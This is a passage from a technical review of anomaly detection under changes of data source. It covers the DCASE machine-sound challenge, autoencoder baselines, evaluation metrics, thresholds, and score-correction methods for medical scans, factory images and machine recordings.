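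The code was also more sensitive than the reconstruction error to some real differences in shape. One network was trained on the right half of the brain and tested with mirror images of the left half as outliers. A classifier trained on the codes had an AUROC of 0.82, while the reconstruction errors did not differ significantly. The linear model predicts this pattern for a shift along the learned manifold.

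*Focus on What Matters* tests only distances in the bottleneck as a sign of unfamiliar data. Abbes, Alzubaidi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,028 ultrasound images from three hospitals, all showing the fluid at the back of the fetal neck, whose thickness helps doctors screen for Down syndrome. They held out each hospital in turn, trained an autoencoder with a 128-number code on the other two, and measured the distance from each held-out image's code to the training codes. The Mahalanobis distance gave AUROCs of 0.868, 0.749 and 0.996 for the three hospitals. These figures measure detection of images from a new hospital, not of fetal disorders.

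### Holding out people and hospitals

A test for new patients must keep all of one person's images in either the training data or the test data. Frotscher and colleagues' training data contained about 461,000 slices from roughly 6,000 scans, or almost 80 per scan, and neighbouring slices are nearly identical. If they had split the slices at random, the network would have trained on close copies of almost every test slice. A threshold based on those test slices would then be too low for new patients, like one based on training errors.

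The same applies to repeated scans. Senellart and colleagues had 545 scans from 302 people and divided them by person. If they had instead held out a random fifth of the scans, and one of a person's two scans was held out, the other would have had about an 80% chance of being in the training data. Dividing by person may still not be enough when a dataset includes relatives, because brain folds are partly heritable. The collection that Guillon and colleagues used includes twins and other relatives.

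Splitting the data by person doesn't test a new scanner, because everyone scanned on the same machine shares its offset. Researchers have to leave out a whole site to do that, as Abbes and colleagues did with each of their three hospitals in turn. The distance separated the third hospital's images from familiar ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.996) but missed many of the second's, so testing on either hospital alone would have been misleading. Any hospital that adopts the system will be a fourth site, and with results this far apart, its staff cannot know in advance how unfamiliar their images will look.

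## Machine sounds recorded under changed conditions: the DCASE challenges

An engineer can record a machine intact and damaged, under one set of conditions and then another, to get normal and anomalous recordings from both an old source and a new one. Hospitals seldom have all four groups. Task 2 of the DCASE challenge (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) has supplied machine recordings of all four kinds every year since 2021. Entrants write a program that gives each recording an anomaly score. The official baseline is an autoencoder, so the yearly rankings compare reconstruction error with dozens of other methods on the same data.

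### Ten clips from the changed condition

*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) describes the current rules. For each type of machine, entrants receive 990 training clips of normal sound from the source domain (the original condition), ten from the target domain (a changed condition), and no faulty clips. The test set has 100 normal and 100 faulty clips, drawn from both domains.

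DCASE's *Noise-aware Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection for Machine Condition Monitoring* (2026) lists how the domains differ for the seven machine types that entrants use to develop their systems. The fan runs at a different wind speed, the gearbox is a different model, and the valve opens and closes in a different pattern. The toy cars differ in model, speed and microphone.

Training clips are labelled by domain, but the clips in the final test aren't. A system must therefore use the same threshold for every clip, whatever condition it was recorded under. The organisers chose this rule because conditions in a factory can change often, or without anyone noticing.

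The first challenge, in 2020, asked only for the detection of unknown faults. In 2021 the organisers added changes of domain but told entrants the domain of each test clip, so a team could adapt its detector to the new condition. Since 2022 they have withheld this information, so a single system has to work in both domains. Since 2023, the machines in the final test have also differed from those used for development. In 2026, the final test used a toy drone, a toothbrush, a sewing machine, a sander and a dust-collecting blower. Entrants got normal training clips for these five machines. They were told which test clips were faulty only for the development machines, so they couldn't tune their settings on the final test clips.

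The two latest challenges also provided extra data to help with background noise. In 2025, entrants could use extra recordings of either the machine alone or the noise alone. In 2026, they got a second channel from a microphone farther from the machine, which picks up relatively more noise.

### The official autoencoder

The baseline first converts a recording into a log-mel spectrogram, which gives the loudness of the sound in each of 128 frequency bands for every slice of time, or frame. Each frame lasts 64 milliseconds and overlaps the next by half. The baseline then joins five consecutive frames into a list of 5 × 128 = 640 numbers, which covers about a fifth of a second. A ten-second clip yields about 309 overlapping lists.

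The encoder has four layers of 128 units and a bottleneck of eight numbers, and the decoder has four more layers of 128 units. The network rebuilds each list separately. If ψₖ is the k-th of K lists and r(ψₖ) its reconstruction, the score of the clip is

s = (1 / 640K) × Σ ‖ψₖ − r(ψₖ)‖²

The score is the mean squared error over the whole clip, so a brief fault has little effect on it, just as a small lesion has little effect on the average error of a large image. A click that falls within two neighbouring frames appears in at most six of the 309 lists. If it triples the error of those six, the clip's score rises by only about 4%.

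The ten target clips have little influence on training because they make up only 1% of the data. Suppose the changed condition adds the same offset, of length 1, to every target clip. Across the training data, this offset produces a variance of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, in its direction. A linear autoencoder would use one of its eight code numbers for that direction only if that direction replaced one with less variance. Otherwise, most of the offset remains in the residual, and normal target clips score higher than normal source clips.

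The baseline's second mode is meant to correct this. It uses the same network but weights the residual by its spread in normal data, as Di Salvo and colleagues did for medical images. It estimates from the training clips how residuals vary in the source domain and, separately, in the target domain. It then measures each residual's Mahalanobis distance under both estimates, keeps the smaller distance and averages over the clip. Only the training clips need domain labels.

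For example, suppose residuals in one frequency band have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the source domain and 0.3 in the target domain, where the background is noisier. A normal target clip with a residual of 0.3 has a distance of 3 by the source estimate and 1 by the target estimate, so it gets the smaller distance, 1. But a faulty source clip with the same residual also gets a distance of 1, because the smaller distance is used whichever domain the clip comes from.

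The target estimate is also unreliable. It consists of 205,120 variances and covariances describing how 640 numbers vary together, but it is calculated from about 3,000 overlapping lists of those numbers, taken from only ten clips.

### Why the metric pairs clips across domains

The organisers compute three figures for each machine. The source AUROC is the chance that a random faulty clip from either domain scores higher than a random normal clip from the source domain. The target AUROC uses the same faulty clips but compares them with normal clips from the target domain. The partial AUROC uses normal clips from both domains and covers only false alarm rates up to 10%.

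The table shows why the faulty clips come from both domains. The scores are invented, and all clips in a group have the same score.

| Group | Score |
|---|---|
| Normal, source | 1 |
| Faulty, source | 2 |
| Normal, target | 3 |
| Faulty, target | 4 |

The detector separates normal from faulty clips perfectly within each domain, so a metric that compared clips only within their own domain would give an AUROC of 1 for both. But no single threshold works for both domains. A threshold of 1.5 flags every normal target clip, and one of 3.5 misses every source fault. Under the DCASE rules, the source AUROC is still 1, but the target AUROC is 0.5 because normal target clips score higher than the source faults and lower than the target faults.

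Both figures use the same faulty clips, so any gap between them comes only from the normal clips. A target AUROC below 0.5 means normal clips from the new condition usually score higher than faulty ones.

The official score is the harmonic mean of all the figures for all the machines, which falls sharply when one value is low. The harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.64, while their ordinary average is 0.70. A system therefore gains little from doing very well in the source domain if it fails in the target domain.

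### The baselines in both domains

Nishida and colleagues trained each baseline five times on the 2026 development machines and averaged the results. The table also includes the corresponding figures from *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025). Each cell gives the source AUROC, then the target AUROC. "Simulated" marks machines whose two-microphone sound the organisers calculated from earlier recordings.

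| Year and machine | Mean squared error | Mahalanobis, smaller distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, toy car | 0.71 / 0.54 | 0.73 / 0.51 |
| 2025, toy train | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.46 |
| 2025, bearing | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.59 |
| 2025, fan | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.78 / 0.39 |
| 2025, gearbox | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 0.52 |
| 2025, slide rail | 0.70 / 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.50 |
| 2025, valve | 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.56 / 0.61 |
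| **2025, average** | **0.67 / 0.53** | **0.67 / 0.51** |
| 2026, toy car (simulated) | 0.70 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| 2026, toy car | 0.76 / 0.38 | 0.77 / 0.53 |
| 2026, bearing (simulated) | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.62 |
| 2026, fan | 0.61 / 0.47 | 0.60 / 0.45 |
| 2026, gearbox (simulated) | 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.74 / 0.53 |
| 2026, slide rail (simulated) | 0.67 / 0.45 | 0.66 / 0.49 |
| 2026, valve (simulated) | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.57 |
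| **2026, average** | **0.67 / 0.53** | **0.67 / 0.55** |

In both years and both modes, the average source AUROC was 0.67, and the average target AUROC was close to chance. The plain autoencoder did as well in the target domain as in the source domain only for the valve. The valve's domains differ in when it opens and closes, which may matter little to a network that processes only a fifth of a second of sound at a time.

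A network with a low target AUROC can still detect faults in the new condition. If half of the faults come from each domain, the target AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for target faults and source faults, each measured against the same normal target clips. For the 2026 toy car, this average is 0.38. The AUROC within the target domain could be as high as 0.76, if every source fault scored below every normal target clip.

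The Mahalanobis mode helped most where the gap between the domains was largest, raising the target AUROC of the 2026 toy car from 0.38 to 0.53. It made results worse for the valve, where the gap was smallest. Results also varied with the random starting weights, and the plain autoencoder's source AUROC for the simulated toy car had a standard deviation of 0.10 over the five training runs.

At low false alarm rates, the baselines found few faults. The organisers rescale the partial AUROC so that guessing gives 0.5, and the plain autoencoder averaged 0.545 on the 2026 development machines. This score means it caught about 14% of the faults, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 10%, compared with 5% for guessing.

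### How other methods compare

In the DCASE (2026) results, the plain autoencoder had an official score of 0.598 on the five machines in the final test and ranked 68th of 175 systems. The Mahalanobis mode scored 0.548 and ranked 137th. Each team could enter up to four systems, and 24 of the 52 teams scored below the plain autoencoder even when judged only by their best system, picked after the results were known.

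The two baselines ranked differently a year earlier. On the eight machines in the 2025 test, the Mahalanobis mode scored 0.565 and the plain autoencoder scored 0.544 (DCASE, 2025). The best systems from 15 of the 35 teams scored below the Mahalanobis mode.

In 2026, scores on the development machines would not have helped anyone choose the better method for the final test. On those machines, the Mahalanobis mode has an official score of 0.577 and the plain autoencoder 0.567, calculated from the organisers' figures. In the final test, the plain autoencoder scored higher, by a much larger margin.

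The table compares the two baselines with the winning system, from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories (MERL). Each value is the harmonic mean of the source and target AUROC.

| 2026 test machine | Mean squared error | Mahalanobis | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy drone | 0.565 | 0.622 | 0.718 |
| Toothbrush | 0.616 | 0.416 | 0.684 |
| Sewing machine | 0.631 | 0.507 | 0.715 |
| Sander | 0.532 | 0.548 | 0.695 |
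| Blower | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.886 |

The winner's official score was 0.702, well ahead of the next team's 0.655. In 2025, the top three teams were much closer, scoring 0.616, 0.616 and 0.612. The scores from the two years aren't directly comparable because the machines were different.

The plain autoencoder was particularly hard to beat on the toothbrush, where only five of the 52 teams had a higher AUROC with their best system.

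Many entrants use a frozen audio encoder, pretrained on a large general collection of sounds, instead of an autoencoder. They store its features for each normal training clip and score a new clip by the distance from its features to the nearest stored ones, as PatchCore does with brain scans.

With this method, even ten target clips are useful, because a normal target clip needs only one close match among them. But they cover the target domain much more thinly than the 990 source clips cover the source domain. If the features vary in about ten independent directions, with the same spread in both domains, the nearest stored clip is about 99^(1/10), or 1.6, times as far away in the target domain. Normal target clips would again score too high, so some entrants divide each distance by the typical spacing of the stored clips nearby.

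A frozen encoder does not always beat the autoencoder. Zhang and Li (2026) used several frozen encoders and adjusted their scores with normal training clips only, but their best system scored 0.552, below the plain autoencoder. In *Robust Train-Normal Calibration for First-Shot Machine Sound Anomaly Detection*, they argue that the main difficulty is the instability of the highest scores among normal clips, which determine the false alarms, rather than the quality of the features.

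The leading systems adapted their encoders to the task. MERL's team trained encoders on simulated two-microphone recordings to produce the features of the clean sound, using the distant microphone as a guide to the noise. It then trained them further with labels such as the machine's speed, or with guessed labels where the organisers supplied none, and combined several of the resulting scores. A system that adapted the BEATs encoder came 17th, with a score of 0.630. Because the entries differ in many ways, we can't tell from the ranking which part of the winning system produced its lead.

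The winner's lead over the system in 58th place came from the second domain. Averaged over the five machines, the winner's AUROCs were 0.738 in the first domain and 0.728 in the second. The system in 58th place did slightly better in the first, at 0.748, but much worse in the second, at 0.524, because normal clips from that domain scored too high. On the toy drone, its AUROCs were 0.778 and 0.303.

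Improving the autoencoder's input has had mixed results. In an abstract on the DCASE website, Andrin Bürli and Sami Hamdan describe using the extra recordings from 2025 to train a filter that removes background noise. They then trained an autoencoder on the filtered sound, adding examples made by blending real ones. Their method beat the baseline on three of the seven development machines.

### Thresholds that flag everything

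Entrants also have to decide whether each clip is normal or faulty. These decisions don't affect the ranking, but the organisers publish how often they were right. The baseline fits a distribution to the scores of its normal training clips and sets its threshold at the 90th percentile, so it should flag about 10% of normal clips.

In 2025, the Mahalanobis mode flagged every test clip of all eight machines. In 2026, it flagged every clip for four of five machines, and the plain autoencoder flagged every clip for the toothbrush. The change of domain can't be the only cause, because the flagged clips include normal ones from the source domain, for which the network had 990 training examples. The threshold was too low even for the familiar condition, which is a common risk when a threshold is set from training errors.

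Other systems missed faults instead. Zhang and Li's best system flagged none of the faults in the toy drone, the toothbrush or the sander.

The published summary of these decisions is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged clips that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty clips that are flagged). This score rewards flagging everything. Half of the test clips are faulty, so a program that flags every clip has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. The winning system had a lower F1 than this on four of the five machines, although its ranking of the clips was far better than chance.

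On the toy drone, the winner's precision was about 0.73 and its recall 0.47, which implies that it flagged roughly 17% of the normal clips. If one clip in a thousand were faulty instead of one in two, the same rates would produce more than 350 false alarms for each fault it found.

### Hidden answers and staged faults

Entrants cannot see the answers to the final test, which is the competition's main advantage over a paper that introduces a new detector. One 2025 entry reported AUROCs above 0.85 on five of the seven development machines, where the answers were available. In the final test, its AUROC was below 0.5 on six of eight machines, and it ranked 121st. Everyone also uses the same recordings and rules, so an untuned baseline cannot make a new method look better than it is.

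However, the final test uses only a few machines, and the order of the two baselines changed between 2025 and 2026. Many of the machines are toys or household devices. For the 2025 test, Harada, Niizumi and colleagues (2025, *ToyADMOS2025*) recorded machines including a toy pet and a remote-controlled toy car. A method's rank on such machines may not carry over to a turbine or a production line.

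The organisers create the faults by damaging the machines. A bearing that wears out over months may pass through stages that a deliberately damaged one never shows, and early detection depends on those stages. The organisers also play recorded factory noise through loudspeakers in the corners of a laboratory, which lets them control the noise but leaves out the echoes and vibrations of a real factory.

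Finally, the organisers choose the changes of condition and always supply ten normal clips from the new condition. A factory that replaces a microphone overnight has no such clips the next morning. Without them, the Mahalanobis mode could not estimate how residuals vary in the new condition, and a nearest-neighbour method would have no clips from that condition to match against. The challenge therefore tests detectors on changes that their users know about and have begun to record, which is easier than handling an unexpected change.

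## Correcting scores and thresholds for a new source

Suppose a factory replaces the microphone that monitors its fans, and the scores of healthy fans rise. The engineers can move the threshold, rescale the scores, add recordings from the new microphone to the reference data, or remove the microphone's influence from the features before scoring. Researchers have tested all four, but mostly on scores that measure the distance to stored features. Only a few tests use reconstruction error.

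### Moving the threshold

The simplest correction keeps the score and resets the threshold to the 95th percentile of scores for normal inputs from the new source. This brings the false alarm rate back to 5% but does not undo the shift. In the model with 50 features, an offset of 0.6 off the plane led the detector to flag 89% of normal inputs. With plenty of normal inputs from the new batch, the threshold would rise from 0.652 to about 1.11. The detector would then catch about 44% of anomalies that lie 0.5 off the plane at right angles to the offset, compared with 70% before the batch changed. It would catch almost none of those that lie in the direction opposite the offset. If the engineers could instead subtract the offset from every residual, they would restore the original 5% false alarm rate and 70% detection rate.

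When normal inputs are few, a rank-based p-value shows how much they can support. If C of the n reference scores are at least as high as the new one,

p = (1 + C) / (n + 1)

With 39 reference subjects, a new subject who scores above all of them gets a p-value of 1/40, or 0.025. This is the lowest possible p-value, however strange the subject's data. If exactly one reference subject scores as high or higher, the p-value is 2/40, or 0.05.

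The formula is valid if the new subject is exchangeable with the 39 reference subjects, which means that every ordering of the 40 scores is equally probable. A healthy new subject then has a 1 in 40 chance of holding each rank, including the highest. This holds for any score, even a bad one, as long as no one used the reference subjects to train it. But if the references come from hospital A and the new patient comes from hospital B, where the scanner raises every score above A's range, every healthy patient at B gets a p-value of 0.025. The false alarm rate at the 5% level is then 100%. Hospital B needs its own reference subjects to restore the guarantee.

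The formula has to count subjects, not slices. Suppose each of the 39 reference subjects supplies 100 brain slices, and a subject's slices all have the same score. Counting slices gives 3,900 references, so a slice that scores above all of them gets a p-value of 1/3,901. But a healthy new subject scores above all 39 one time in 40, and then all 100 of that subject's slices get this p-value.

*LLmFPCA-detect* (Dubey, Guha and colleagues, 2025) applies subject-level ranks to people who write texts at irregular times, such as customers who post reviews. A language model turns each text into a few numbers. The score, which does not use an autoencoder, measures how far these numbers depart from the reference group's average over time, weighted by their usual spread. The method scores each person over seven overlapping periods, which gives seven chances of a false alarm. To correct for this, it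 compares each period's score with each reference subject's highest score over all the periods.

They chose not to reconstruct a person's whole history, because a change in December would alter the reconstructed value for March and could cause a false alarm for that month. An autoencoder that compresses a whole recording into one code can spread errors in the same way.

Unnoticed anomalies among the references can also cause missed detections. If two of the 39 have an undiagnosed disease and very high scores, a patient who scores above only the other 37 gets a p-value of 3/40, or 0.075, and is not flagged at the 5% level. Dubey and colleagues offer corrections for such contamination, and their method does not classify a person who has no comparable references.

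A threshold can fail even without a new source. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (Sánchez Andreu, 2026) rechecks the claims in its first version, from January. That version compared detectors on vibration recordings of bearings that ran until they failed. The detectors scored each short window by the Mahalanobis distance of its features from those of early windows in the same run. The threshold was the 99.9th percentile of the early windows' scores, and the first version described this as a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

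On other normal recordings from the same runs, the actual false-alarm rate ranged from 0.05% to 16.6% for one network and from 2.1% to 4.6% for another. Each threshold was set from 3,720 windows, but these overlapped and came from only 120 recordings. The first version's most striking result was that one detector flagged late windows 859.5 times as often as normal ones, but the rate for normal windows was based on only four flagged windows.

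The audit found a related error in a second collection of bearings, where the reference data ended at 20% of each bearing's life, which nobody can know in advance. Of 17 warnings, 15 came within a minute after the reference data ended, so the detector was probably responding to that cutoff instead of to wear. With reference periods of a fixed length, the detector succeeded on six of nine bearings, with a median warning of 1.5 minutes. Ten ordinary vibration measurements succeeded on all nine, with a median warning of 74 minutes.

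### Rescaling the score

A single threshold works poorly when normal scores are spread differently in the old and new conditions. Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization*, address this for machine sounds scored by the distance to the nearest stored normal clip. They divide each distance by the local spacing of the stored clips:

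score(x) = the smallest value, over all stored clips y, of d(x, y) / (sum of the distances from y to its K nearest stored clips)

Suppose K is 1, stored clips from the old condition lie 0.1 apart, and the few from the new condition lie 0.3 apart. A typical normal clip is 0.1 from its nearest stored clip in the old condition and 0.3 in the new one, so a threshold of 0.2 on the plain distance would flag it in the new condition. Dividing each distance by the spacing around the nearest stored clip gives typical normal clips from both conditions a score of 1. A faulty clip from the old condition that lies 0.3 from the nearest old clip, and far from the new ones, scores 3.

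The official DCASE baseline also allows for wider variation in the new condition, but it does so for every clip, while this method does so only near stored clips from the new condition. The method needs no domain labels or retraining, and Wilkinghoff and colleagues report that it consistently improved detection with several kinds of features. But it does need stored clips from the new condition. Without them, the stored clips nearest to a normal new clip are the tightly spaced old ones, and the new clip scores 3, the same as the fault.

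*Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration* (Mkrtchian, 2026) replaces each distance with its rank among the distances of normal training clips from the same domain. If a distance of 0.3 exceeds 99% of the normal distances in the old domain and 50% of those in the new one, it becomes 0.99 for a clip from the old domain and 0.50 for a clip from the new one. Test clips have no domain label, so the method weights the two ranks by how close the clip is to the stored clips of each domain.

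Ten clips from the new domain give only a rough ranking, so Mkrtchian blends each domain's ranks with ranks among all 1,000 training clips. The domain's own ranks get the weight n/(n + m), where n is its number of clips and m is a setting. With m = 10, this weight is 50% for the new domain and 99% for the old one, which has 990 clips. With m = 0, there is no blending.

Even then, one in 11 normal clips from the new condition should score above all ten stored ones. The method therefore has to extrapolate beyond the observed scores to set a threshold for 5% false alarms. For this and other reasons, including wrong guesses about a clip's domain, Mkrtchian claims only that the false alarm rates become roughly equal across domains and does not guarantee their level.

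To choose settings such as m without faulty clips, Mkrtchian repeatedly sets aside half of the normal clips from each domain and prefers the settings that make the score distributions of the two held-out sets most alike. A score that gives every clip the same value would meet this criterion perfectly but detect nothing, so Mkrtchian first discards the settings that did worst on the development machines. The complete procedure therefore uses some anomaly labels.

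On the DCASE 2025 test, choosing settings by their results on the development machines gave an official score of 0.558, below the better of the two baselines. Choosing them by the new criterion gave 0.593, and about 0.61 with more settings to choose from. That would have placed fourth among 35 teams, although the answers were public by then. The criterion was less useful on data from 2023 and 2024, where setting m to 0 did as well or better.

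The average gap between source and target AUROC also hides large differences between machines. In 2025, calibration moved it from 13.8 points in favour of the source to 1.2 in favour of the target, but the average absolute gap fell only from 15.1 to 14.0 points. Calibration must therefore have overcorrected some machines while leaving large gaps in others. Mkrtchian also tested the local-spacing method, which scored 0.610 on the 2025 test but did worse than uncorrected distances on the development machines, so a team relying on the development results would have rejected it.

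Both rescaling methods need data from the new condition. *ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) uses only the new image, on the idea that a change of lighting affects most of the image while a scratch affects a small part. It divides the image into 256 patches, converts them into features with a frozen network and subtracts the nearest stored normal patch from each. It then splits the 256 residuals into a part that follows a few patterns across many patches and a part that is large in only a few patches, and computes the score from the second part.

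If a new lamp adds 2 to one feature in every patch and a scratch adds 5 to another feature in three patches, the ideal split removes the 2s and keeps the 5s. In practice, the split also removes parts of real defects.

| Test images | AUROC, full residual | AUROC, shared part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Engine blades, changed conditions, all defects | 0.678 | 0.729 |
| Engine blades, "breakdown" defects only | 0.889 | 0.780 |
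| Four kinds of product, unchanged conditions | 0.989 | 0.913 |

The other three kinds of blade defect became easier to detect. On pictures of bottles, a threshold set for 5% false alarms flagged every normal picture after Muhamath added noise, but only 5% after the removal. However, Muhamath had used the bottles to choose the method's settings. The split is imperfect because a shared pattern is not a reliable sign of a harmless change. In the bottle pictures, the residuals of real defects were even more concentrated in a few patterns than those of the added noise.

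### Adding normal inputs from the new source

A change of source can hurt a detector by erasing the difference between normal and faulty inputs, or by making the reference data out of date while that difference remains. Cao and colleagues prove that applying the same reversible change to every image, such as adding a fixed offset, doesn't lower the best possible detection rate at any false alarm rate. A shift that varies from image to image can remove information, for example when glare sometimes brightens the same spot as a defect.

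One study tested whether a new condition mainly makes the features less useful or mainly makes the stored normal images a poor reference. It kept four pretrained networks frozen, scored factory images by their distance to stored features, and examined conditions that lowered the AUROC by at least five points. Rebuilding the reference from 16 normal images of each new condition recovered between 93% and 99% of the lost AUROC for the typical condition. So the features still separated defects from normal parts, and most of the loss came from comparing new images with normal images from a different condition.

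Their own method, Renormaly, trains a network to reconstruct the features that a frozen network computes from normal images, and uses the residual as the score. Before any images from the new setup arrive, they vary the brightness, colour and background of the old images and record the directions in which the features move. If a new image's residual is unusually large in these directions across most patches, they shrink it to the normal level. They take the median over patches, so a small defect hardly affects the adjustment.

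When a few verified normal images are available, the method also subtracts part of their average residual. That average contains both the shift and the chance peculiarities of those few images, so the method weights it:

w = 1 − (estimated noise in the average) / (squared length of the observed shift)

In the model with 50 features, the squared offset is 0.36 and the noise in one residual adds up to 0.48. The average of four residuals contains a quarter of that noise, 0.12, so the observed shift has a squared length of about 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48 and w is 0.75. If the source has not changed, the observed shift consists only of noise and w is close to zero. The table uses the typical value of w and gives the share of normal inputs from the new source that the model's original threshold would flag.

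| Normal inputs from the new source | Full average subtracted | Weighted average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 89% |
| 1 | 96% | 57% |
| 4 | 32% | 23% |
| 16 | 9% | 9% |

With only one normal input from the new source, subtracting its full residual from later residuals is worse than doing nothing, because its noise adds to that of every later input. Even with 16 inputs, the false alarm rate is almost twice the intended 5%, so the threshold needs adjusting too.

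Cao and colleagues found the same pattern on a benchmark of metal parts, circuit boards and piled bags. Their method had an AUROC of 0.854 with no images from the new setup, 0.882 with one and 0.913 with four. Subtracting the full average lowered the one-image AUROC to 0.865, but with four images the two versions differed by only 0.005. The best competing method's AUROC rose from 0.746 without new images to 0.887 with four.

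*Toward Training-Free Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection in 3D Medical Images* (Le Gia, 2026) uses no reference data and compares the scans in a new batch with one another. The method converts small blocks of each brain scan into features with a frozen network, then finds the most similar block in every other scan. A block's score is its average distance to the closest 10% of these matches. Healthy tissue looks similar across people, so its blocks have close matches, while tumours vary and usually don't. An offset common to the whole batch cancels out because every scan has it.

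Le Gia tested the method on 115 healthy people and 65 patients with brain metastases, then split the scans at random into smaller batches.

| Scans compared with one another | AUROC per person | Average precision per voxel |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.970 | 38.4% |
| 90 | 0.969 | 38.3% |
| 45 | 0.968 | 37.2% |
| 30 | 0.959 | 34.3% |
| 15 | 0.954 | 21.3% |

Le Gia recommends at least 30 scans, so the method is better suited to screening a collection than to diagnosing one patient. In a batch of 15, the closest 10% of the matches is a single scan.

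The AUROCs per person should be read with caution because the healthy people and the patients came from different collections. Le Gia raises this problem with two reconstruction methods that were trained on the healthy collection and separated the groups almost perfectly. On one type of scan, a denoising autoencoder had an AUROC of 1.000 per person but a Dice score of only 0.08 for marking the tumours, against 0.29 for Le Gia's method. The high scores it gave patients therefore came mostly from something other than the tumours. Le Gia's own method is probably less affected by the difference between collections because it uses only the 17 closest of the 179 other scans, and 64 of those 179 come from the same collection as the patient.

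The same rule can miss a repeated fault. If 20 of 180 scans have the same artefact in the same place, each matches 19 others there, more than the 17 required, so the artefact gets a low score. Le Gia did not observe this failure with tumours, which differ in shape and position. It's more likely in a factory, where one worn tool can put the same scratch on every tenth part.

### Removing the source from the representation

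Another approach is to train the network so that its code contains no information about the source. *Revisiting batch effect correction* (Harrar and Shaham, 2026) does this for single-cell data with an autoencoder and a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to predict a cell's batch from its code, while the encoder learns to produce codes that make this prediction fail. The decoder receives the batch label separately, so it can add the batch's typical features back when it reconstructs the cell.

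The proof that the code retains all the biology assumes that biology and batch are independent. If a disease occurs only in the second batch, the discriminator could recognise that batch by the disease, so training would push the disease out of the code. If all of that batch's cells are diseased, the decoder can learn that cells labelled "batch 2" look diseased and will reconstruct them well, so reconstruction error would miss the disease.

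To limit this problem, Harrar and Shaham first group the cells into clusters and remove batch information only in clusters that contain cells from several batches, but they still report partial overcorrection in a test where each of two batches had a cell type that the other lacked. On those data, the agreement between the clusters and the known cell types was 0.744, where 1 is perfect. A separate method that also trains on cell-type labels reached 0.851 with labels for 20% of the cells in the new batch and 0.955 with labels for 70%. More labels did not always help on another collection, where agreement was 0.982 with 20% of the labels, about 0.02 with 30% to 50%, and 0.987 with 60%. They didn't compute anomaly scores for either method.

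If the reference data come from several sources, a network can learn how sources differ before a new one appears, an approach called domain generalization. Jacob and Diao (2025), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains*, use measurements from 93 runs of ten data-processing programs, each run under particular settings and workloads. In 34 of the runs, experimenters deliberately caused faults such as a failed process. Jacob and Diao train a VAE that encodes what is specific to a run's conditions separately from what all conditions share, so that detection can rely on the shared part.

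Two versions of the method reached peak F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.76, against 0.66 for the best earlier method. Peak F1 is the highest F1 score over all thresholds, and finding it requires anomaly labels. The results therefore show that the ranking of normal and faulty moments improved under new conditions, but they don't show that a threshold chosen beforehand would have worked.

Aligning the features of two sources can itself create false alarms. In *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation*, Tran, Nguyen and Vo (2025) study a hospital with few patient records that borrows data from a larger one. A trained network makes the two hospitals' features similar, and an autoencoder flags the 5% of records with the largest reconstruction errors. They ask which of the flagged records are really unusual.

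An ordinary test gives the wrong answer because the hospital chose these records for being extreme. If someone picks the largest of 20 normal measurements and tests it as if it were chosen at random, it will appear significant at the 5% level about 64% of the time. Tran and colleagues calculate how extreme a record should be given that the networks flagged it. In 120 repetitions of a hospital example, the false positive rate was 0.45 with the ordinary test and 0.050 with the corrected test, against an intended rate of 0.05. Over 240 repetitions, the rates were 0.70 and 0.052. The calculation assumes normally distributed noise whose variances and covariances the user knows or can estimate from separate data.

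The test compares a flagged record with the unflagged records from the same hospital. Any offset shared by all of these records cancels out, so a new scanner alone should not make a record significant. The effect of a disease shared by all of them would also cancel out.

### When the whole batch has the same fault

Suppose the factory replaces its microphone on the same day that it starts fitting every fan with defective bearings. The microphone adds (0.6, 0) to every residual, and the defect adds (0, 0.5), so every new recording has the residual (0.6, 0.5), apart from noise. A method that subtracts the shift common to all the new recordings reduces their residuals to (0, 0), and the fans appear healthy. If the factory keeps the old reference, the alarm stays on, but a harmless microphone that added (0.6, 0.5) would also set it off. The recordings would be identical in both cases, so no calculation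 on them alone can show whether the fans are defective.

The table shows what each method would do with a fault shared by a whole new batch.

| Method | Score | Normal data needed from the new source | Fault shared by the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey and colleagues | Weighted departure from an average | None | Flagged, like any new source |
| Wilkinghoff and colleagues | Distance to stored features | Some clips | Missed if the stored clips have it |
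| Mkrtchian | Distance to stored features | Ten clips | Missed if the stored clips have it |
| Muhamath | Distance to stored features | None | Partly removed if it spreads across the image |
| Cao and colleagues | Feature reconstruction error | None to four verified images | Kept if the normal images are sound |
| Le Gia | Distance to features of other scans | None, but 30 or more scans | Missed |
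| Tran and colleagues | Reconstruction error | None, but other records from the same hospital | Missed |

Engineers need information from outside the batch to separate the microphone's effect from the defect. For example, they can use inputs verified as normal. If they take apart a few fans, confirm that the bearings are sound and record those fans with the new microphone, the average residual is (0.6, 0). Subtracting it from the other fans' residuals leaves (0, 0.5), which is the effect of the defect. The verification has to be independent of the score, because choosing the fans with the lowest scores in the new batch would only select the least noisy defective ones.

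Replicates are measurements of the same item under both conditions, and the item doesn't have to be healthy. A defective fan has the residual (0, 0.5) with the old microphone and (0.6, 0.5) with the new one. The difference, (0.6, 0), is the microphone's contribution. In biology, a laboratory can divide one blood sample between two batches. Harrar and Shaham note that batch effects can make measurements of identical samples differ substantially. The correction assumes that the new condition adds the same offset to every item. If the microphone amplifies loud fans more than quiet ones, engineers need replicates of both.

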